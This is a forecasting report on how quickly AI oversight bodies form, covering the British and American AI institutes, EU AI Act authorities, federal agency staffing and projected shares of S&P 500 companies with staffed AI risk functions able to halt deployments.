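Britain built its AI testing body unusually quickly. The government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department responsible had one AI researcher (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Eleven weeks later, the taskforce had an advisory board and four research partnerships, according to the AI Security Institute's *First Progress Report*. By late October it had tripled the capacity of its research team (Hogarth, 2023), and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers.

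The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the federal standards agency. The table counts months from each announcement.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Head named | 2 | 3 |
| First public output | 6 (demonstrations at an international summit) | 9 (draft guidance on preventing misuse) |
| Work with developers on unreleased models | 9 to 10 (testing had begun) | 10 (agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI) |

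Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in its first budget, less than a tenth of what the British taskforce received. Yet both took about ten months to get access to unreleased models, perhaps because access depended on persuading a few companies. Funding probably had more effect on how much testing the institutes could do. The American institute published its first test results in November 2024, from joint work with the British institute.

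Both institutes have since changed their names and remits. The British body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on helping industry and assessing foreign models. A forecaster who searched only for the original names would wrongly conclude that both institutes had closed.

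The British institute has kept some of its early leaders. Jade Leung joined in October 2023, was its chief technology officer by May 2024, and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October 2026 the institute was testing the newest models and helping to plan for incidents involving AI agents.

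The institute is still a directorate of a government department, and it can't order a company to delay a model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the AI minister telling developers "do not release the system" if they can't adequately control the risks. This was an appeal, but the minister also promised to legislate where necessary.

### National authorities in the EU

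The EU's AI Act gave member states until August 2, 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and can impose penalties. A notifying authority approves the organizations that certify some high-risk systems. Most states missed the deadline, though sources differ slightly in what they count.

| Date | Measure | Member states, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
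| September 3, 2025 | On the European Commission's official list | 7 |
| April 2026 | Main contact authority on the Commission's list | 8, of which 3 were awaiting final adoption |
| June 17, 2026 | Both kinds of authority named | 9 |

The first figure comes from ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) and the second from the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The third comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national laws. It counts another 12 states with a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and 6 with none of these.

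Nine of the 27 states had finished by June 2026, but Italy, Slovenia and Finland did so between October 2025 and January 2026, so at most six met the deadline. If six did, the rise to nine in ten and a half months implies a 10-to-90 time of about seven years, or under four years if only four states were on time. The pace could pick up soon because several draft laws are well advanced. Poland's lower house, for example, passed its law on June 11.

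Even the count of nine is disputable. The Future of Life Institute includes Denmark, where a law naming three authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. Both sources could be right if the 2025 law didn't cover the rules that began to apply in August 2026, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

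States moved faster when they only had to list existing bodies. All 27 have identified which existing authorities protect fundamental rights under the Act. Ireland gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies, and in September 2025 its government called the country fully ready to enforce the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. But the government didn't expect to open the office that would coordinate those bodies until August 2026.

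The delays have also affected the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the EU's 2026 amendment was meant to address problems including the difficulty of setting up national governance and a lack of technical standards. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Governments' slow progress therefore gave companies more time before they need their own functions.

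The most capable general models fall under the Commission's AI Office instead of the national authorities. Since August 2, 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, the Office has been able to demand documents and access to models and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A few days before that date, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The British institute reached about the same size in its first year, but it lacks the Office's legal powers.

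### American access to models before release

The United States has used the power to stop a model without first setting up a public regulator to decide when to do so. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

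In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't check how many people do the testing, what a model has to pass, or who decides when it fails. The events of June show that the government can stop a release within days using a law written for another purpose, but not that it has a working office for judging models. A forecaster shouldn't count one until there is evidence of its staff and procedures. The White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies to set up their own safety teams, doesn't provide that evidence.

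### Why staff and money come late

A minister or agency head can add a title to someone's job with a memo, but hiring a specialist means advertising a post, ranking the candidates under civil service rules and often waiting for a security clearance. The average federal hire in the United States takes about 100 days. Pay is another obstacle, because ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025 and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

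Budgets add a longer delay. The White House sent Congress its fiscal 2025 budget on March 11, 2024, 17 days before the memo that required chief AI officers. The first budget that could fully reflect the memo was for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, about 18 months after the memo. This may explain some of the missing requests in Wang and colleagues' study. In its 2024 plan, the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

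A new administration had taken office by the time the money could have arrived. The Small Business Administration told auditors that all 21 AI uses on its 2024 list had been retired, never deployed or paused by March 2025. FedScoop reported that the pause was partly to let new officials review them, and that the agency's CIO post changed hands several times in those months. Turnover was already a problem in 2004, when GAO found that federal CIOs typically stayed about two years, though CIOs themselves thought they needed three to five to be effective.

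Reorganizations can also reduce an office's influence. The Pentagon closed its first AI center in 2022 and passed the work to a chief digital and AI officer who reported to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 it moved that officer down a level, under the head of research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026. In February 2026 the Pentagon had 378 AI uses and three people in its oversight office. Staff elsewhere in the military share the oversight work, but GAO recommended that the Pentagon do more to meet its need for staff who work on responsible AI.

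Meanwhile, federal use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Job cuts have widened the gap between AI use and oversight. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said the cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking what the department's AI does.

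In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue that an employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, but new rules take months or years because of constraints built into government, namely fixed budgets, civil service protections and the need to justify decisions in public. The paper is theoretical and presents no new measurements.

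The British government got around many of these obstacles when it set up its institute. The institute had funding before it had a chair, and it also had the prime minister's support and a summit to prepare for. Most agencies have none of these advantages, so its speed is closer to a best case than an average.

### Estimates for each stage

The times below run from the order, law or announcement to when a typical office completes the stage. They aren't 10-to-90 times, and all but the first two entries for agencies are based on only a few cases.

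| Stage | Agency managing its own AI | New body that tests or supervises AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person is named | 2 months under a direct order | 2 to 3 months for a testing institute; 2 to 3 years for an EU state's authorities |
| A mandate is written | 6 months for a plan; 2 years or more for rules that cover each risky use | 6 to 12 months for an institute; as long as the law takes for a regulator |
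| Staff and budget follow | 3 to 5 years, and longer in some cases | 1 to 2 years with money and political support; 3 years or more without |
| Authority to stop or escalate is granted | About 2 years | 2 years or more by new law; days if an existing law can be used |
| The function is independently checked | 1 to 4 years for a first outside review | 2 to 5 years |

Agencies get the authority to stop AI systems before they get staff because the White House could grant that authority by memo. To use it well, they still need people who can tell which systems are dangerous. An agency could therefore formally reach the fourth stage, authority, years before the third, staff, so a forecaster should count the function as working only once the agency has reached both.

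The staffing estimate for agencies is the least certain in the table. It is based mainly on the Pentagon office, which may be unusually slow, and on the small budget requests of 2024. A yearly count of the people who work on AI risk in each of the 24 major agencies would improve the estimate more than another survey of which agencies have an officer.

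## Making a forecast for AI risk functions

About 10% of the largest listed American companies probably have a staffed AI risk function that can halt a deployment. The share will probably be about 25% at the end of 2030 and 44% at the end of 2035. These figures average three scenarios and depend on several judgments. Each is marked below so that forecasters can replace any they disagree with and recalculate.

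### Starting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar efforts turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes how a forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds the spread of their results, and places the new case within that spread. The article retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. His team expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year estimate a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen class gives roughly the right range.

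Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for an unfamiliar technology. In an interview quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2023), Kahneman advises using more than one class and thinking harder if their results differ, and the results of the earlier cases differ a lot.

| Group | Stage counted | Start | 10-to-90 time | Legal mandate | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
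| Large American companies | Security chief named | 1995 | About 30 years | For few | Weak; different groups |
| Large financial institutions | Chief risk officer named | 1993 | About 20 years | For few, and late | Fair; the sample changes |
| The same institutions | Company-wide risk program | Before 2006 | About 27 years | For few | Fair; the sample changes |
| Large American banks | Risk officer among the five best-paid executives | By 1994 | About 36 years | No | Good, but pay is only a sign of authority |
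| Large financial institutions | Board meets the risk officer in executive session | Before 2008 | About 50 years | No | Fair; the sample changes |
| French towns with over 50,000 residents | Data protection officer named | 2018 | About 7 years | Yes | Fair; starting share assumed |
| Large companies | Chief AI officer named | About 2023 | About 10 years | No | Weak; surveys disagree |
| Frontier AI developers | Safety framework published | 2023 | 2 to 4 years | No, but a public promise | Good, but only 20 companies |

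Estimates differ mostly because they count different stages. Organizations can name someone or publish a document in a few years, but financial institutions took 27 to 50 years to establish programs and grant rank and access to the board. A staffed function with authority to halt a deployment resembles those later stages, so the forecast starts from the same range. The central figure of 35 years is a judgment.

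Recent figures on AI show the same pattern. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) covers the AI risks that large companies warn investors about. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and Soro, 2026) counts companies with an AI policy, including those in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. Henderson and Smith (2026) give figures on boards in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*.

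| Step | Change in share | Implied 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk | 12% to 83%, 2023 to 2025 | About 2.5 years |
| S&P 500 companies that cite a director's AI experience | 11% to 37%, 2022 to 2026 | About 11 years |
| Russell 1000 companies with an AI policy | 15% to 21%, 2025 to 2026 | About 11 years |
| S&P 500 boards with a technology committee | 10% to 17%, 2018 to 2026 | About 57 years |

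Creating a new committee takes more work than issuing a warning. Many boards will never want such a committee because they assign technology oversight to the audit committee.

### Whether new things spread faster than they used to

If practices in general spread faster today, a forecast for AI based on times from the 1990s and 2000s will be too long. The best-known evidence of faster spread is about countries adopting technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after invention. This lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and the internet didn't start it. Comin and Hobijn note that it can't continue forever.

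A technology can arrive in a country early and still be little used. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured adoption delays and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average delay ranged from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet, and poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies. But the gap in how intensively they used them had widened, and on average non-Western countries used them at 47% of the Western level. Similarly, organizations could name an AI officer early but give that officer few staff.

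The newest data can make diffusion look faster than it was. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average delay of only two years for 4G mobile networks. But 4G appeared in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so the average leaves out any country with a delay of more than 14 years. Fink and colleagues also found that developing countries had caught up in their use of mobile networks, but their data for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it.

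None of these studies measures how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) measured this for 31 electrical products in American homes between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual market, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. Adoption therefore sped up by about 2% a year. However, rising incomes, the business cycle, demographic change and the kinds of products on sale explained almost all of the increase, and no separate trend remained after accounting for them.

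Later work also casts doubt on a steady trend. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) followed four products across several countries and found that consumers' readiness to adopt fell in one period, then rose from the mid-1990s to 2004.

The forecast makes no allowance for general acceleration. This is a judgment, made because the 2% household trend came largely from richer consumers and different products, and neither gives a company a reason to hire risk staff sooner. If the trend did apply to risk functions, 30 years of it would cut the starting time from 35 years to 19. Anything that speeds up AI risk functions in particular belongs in the adjustments below.

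### Adjusting the starting time

Each multiplier in the table is a judgment. A figure above 1 means that companies build the function faster than the reference cases did.

| Cause | Multiplier | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Laws already adopted | 1 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Incidents | 1.1 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Insurers | 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Staff that companies can reuse | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Chance of reversal | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 |

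The EU's AI Act will push some American companies that do business in Europe to build AI risk functions. But the closest reference cases are all financial institutions, which face stricter supervision than most companies, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

The scenarios include the effect of a new law, and data on company AI policies provide a rough check on its size. Castro and colleagues report that the share of large companies in continental Europe with an AI policy rose from around one in five to more than half in a year. The log-odds rose over three times as fast as in the Russell 1000, which is close to the central estimate for a binding law. But the EU's law doesn't apply in Britain itself, and over four in ten large British companies also have a policy, so European companies may have moved faster for other reasons.

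**Incidents and insurers.** Banks in the reference cases also had losses and scandals, so only an unusual number of AI incidents would justify adjusting the forecast. The breaches of 2026 suggest a small adjustment. Insurers' decisions to exclude AI from their policies don't justify one, because an exclusion gives a company little reason to hire anyone.

**Reusable staff** are the strongest reason to expect AI functions sooner. According to IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond privacy. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes committees and task forces that draw on existing resources for AI governance. The title of chief AI officer is also spreading two to three times as fast as the earlier titles did. The multiplier is only 1.5 because borrowed staff may have no time to spare. In a survey of more than 1,800 privacy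 professionals by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security specialists, 43% called their privacy budget underfunded and half expected a cut within a year.

The reversal multiplier of 0.9 covers only the extra risk that AI functions go out of favor, because the reference times already allow for posts that organizations dropped. Corporate practices can go out of favor quickly. The share of Russell 1000 companies disclosing their directors' race or ethnicity fell from 94% in 2024 to 61% in 2026 (Castro et al.). A risk function is harder to undo than a disclosure, but a company can stop funding the function without announcing it.

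Together the multipliers come to about 1.5, which shortens the 35 years to about 24.

### Counting an incident and its law once

Suppose a severe AI incident in 2027 leads to a law that takes effect in January 2029. A forecaster might double the hazard rate because of the incident and double it again because of the law. In the forecast below, that would put the share at 76% by the end of 2035 instead of 54%.

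The evidence doesn't support the extra doubling. Only companies that suffer an incident themselves might double their rate. For other companies, the direct effect adds less than half a percentage point here. The incident affects them mainly by bringing the law forward, so the forecast uses an earlier date for the law and keeps the same multiplier.

### What exists in 2026

The forecast covers the companies in the S&P 500 on December 31, 2026. A company counts if it meets three conditions:

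- It has the equivalent of at least two full-time staff managing AI risk.
- They have a written right to halt a deployment.
- The company can show a dated case from the past two years in which they used or rehearsed that right.

Companies that disappear in a merger drop out of the count.

Nobody has measured this share, so the starting figure of 10% and the range of 5% to 15% are judgments. The closest evidence is a 2026 poll by ISACA, in which 12% of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In the same poll, 32% thought they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, and 56% didn't know how long it would take. The 12% may include companies with a tested process but no dedicated staff.

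Other measures give very different figures. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 9% of 3,048 listed American companies disclosed an AI policy and 8% disclosed board oversight of AI. The share with a policy was higher among large companies, at 21% of the Russell 1000, but a company can have a policy without staff to carry it out. Job titles are an even less reliable measure. In Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), 48% of respondents reported having a chief AI officer, but only 4% said that officer had the final decision on major AI investments.

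Organizations' plans are no better as a basis for a forecast. IAPP (2023) reported in December that 60% of organizations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably create one within 12 months. That figure, like the one from the 2005 survey on chief risk officers, combines organizations that already had the function with those that only expected to create it.

### Three scenarios

If the share of companies with the function starts at 10% and follows a logistic curve that reaches 90% in 24 years, it will be 37% after nine years. To reach 37% by then, about 4% of the companies without the function would have to create it each year, after allowing for closures. The forecast uses this same rate every year so that the effect of a law can be modeled by multiplying it. With a constant rate, the share in the middle years is up to five percentage points higher than on the logistic curve.

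- **No new law:** The rate stays at 4% a year.
- **A binding law:** From January 2031, a law requires most of these companies to have the function, and the rate doubles to 8%.
- **A severe incident, then a law:** An incident in 2027 brings the same law forward to January 2029.

Doubling the rate is a judgment, and it assumes that someone enforces the law. The multiplier is lower than the earlier estimate of 3 because the earlier estimate covers only naming a person. The dates are judgments too. After the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks had until 2015 to appoint a chief risk officer, so two years from incident to deadline would be quick.

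| Share at the end of | No new law | Binding law | Incident, then law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 17% (9–28%) | 17% (9–28%) | 17% (9–28%) |
| 2030 | 24% (12–39%) | 24% (12–39%) | 30% (14–58%) |
| 2032 | 30% (16–48%) | 35% (18–65%) | 41% (19–76%) |
| 2035 | 38% (21–60%) | 50% (25–85%) | 54% (26–89%) |

The low figures assume that 5% of companies have the function now and that 2% of the rest create it each year, about the rate implied by the unadjusted 35-year starting time. The high figures assume 15% now and 8% a year. The law multiplies the rate by 1.5 in the low case and by 3 in the high case. In each scenario, the range should have about an 80% chance of containing the true share, which is also a judgment.

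The law makes less difference than one might expect because it arrives late and companies still have to hire people. But the first count after a deadline could be well above these figures because the multiplier spreads the law's effect evenly over time.

The overall forecast assigns a 55% chance to no new law, 25% to a binding law and 20% to an incident followed by a law. These weights are the least certain judgments in the forecast. They reflect the American government's preference for voluntary commitments and the EU's decision to postpone its own duties. The weighted average across these scenarios is 17% in 2028, 25% in 2030, 33% in 2032 and 44% in 2035.

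### Checking the forecast

No existing source would show whether any of the scenarios had come true. ISS counts policies and board oversight, as do Castro and colleagues, but neither counts staff or the right to halt a deployment.

Without a new law, the best test would be a direct count, in which two people score each company from its filings and its answers to a short questionnaire. A random sample of 100 companies would have a margin of error of about eight points, too wide to tell 24% from 30%, so it would be better to contact all 500 companies. Those that refuse to answer should stay in the count as unknown, and the result should be a range, with the low end assuming that none of them has a function and the high end assuming that all of them do.

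Under a binding law, a public register could replace most of that work if companies had to report their staff and any halted deployments. A register of names alone, like the French one for data protection officers, would show only whether companies had named someone. For a law that follows an incident, the forecaster would need the same register and a count from before the incident. Without the earlier count, functions that already existed would look like a response to the incident.

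Counting the share for the first time at the end of 2028 would be the most useful way to correct the forecast. If the share were 25%, the rate since 2026 would have been about 9% a year, and continuing at that rate would bring the share to about 60% in 2035. If the share were 12%, the rate would have been about 1% a year, and the share would reach only about 19% in 2035. Two years is a short record, so a forecaster should probably move about halfway from the old estimate to the new one.

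Until then, other signs can move the estimate. The thresholds are judgments.

| Sign | Now | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with a tested process for shutting AI down | 12% | Over 20% by 2028 | Still under 15% in 2028 |
| Russell 1000 companies with an AI policy | 21% | Over 45% by 2028 | Under 30% in 2028 |
| The EU's duties for high-risk AI | Due in December 2027 | They start on time and regulators inspect companies | The EU postpones them again |
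| Insurers | Mostly questionnaires and exclusions | They refuse cover without a tested way to halt AI | They simply exclude AI |
| Privacy and security budgets | Half of privacy staff expect cuts | Companies add staff for AI | Cuts continue while AI duties grow |

Shareholder pressure is another sign, though it has been weak so far. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 49% of American investors want a committee charter or similar document to set out the board's oversight of AI. But shareholders submitted only nine proposals about companies' use of AI in the 2025 season, the same number as the year before. A successful proposal should change the estimate only if it asks for staff or authority.
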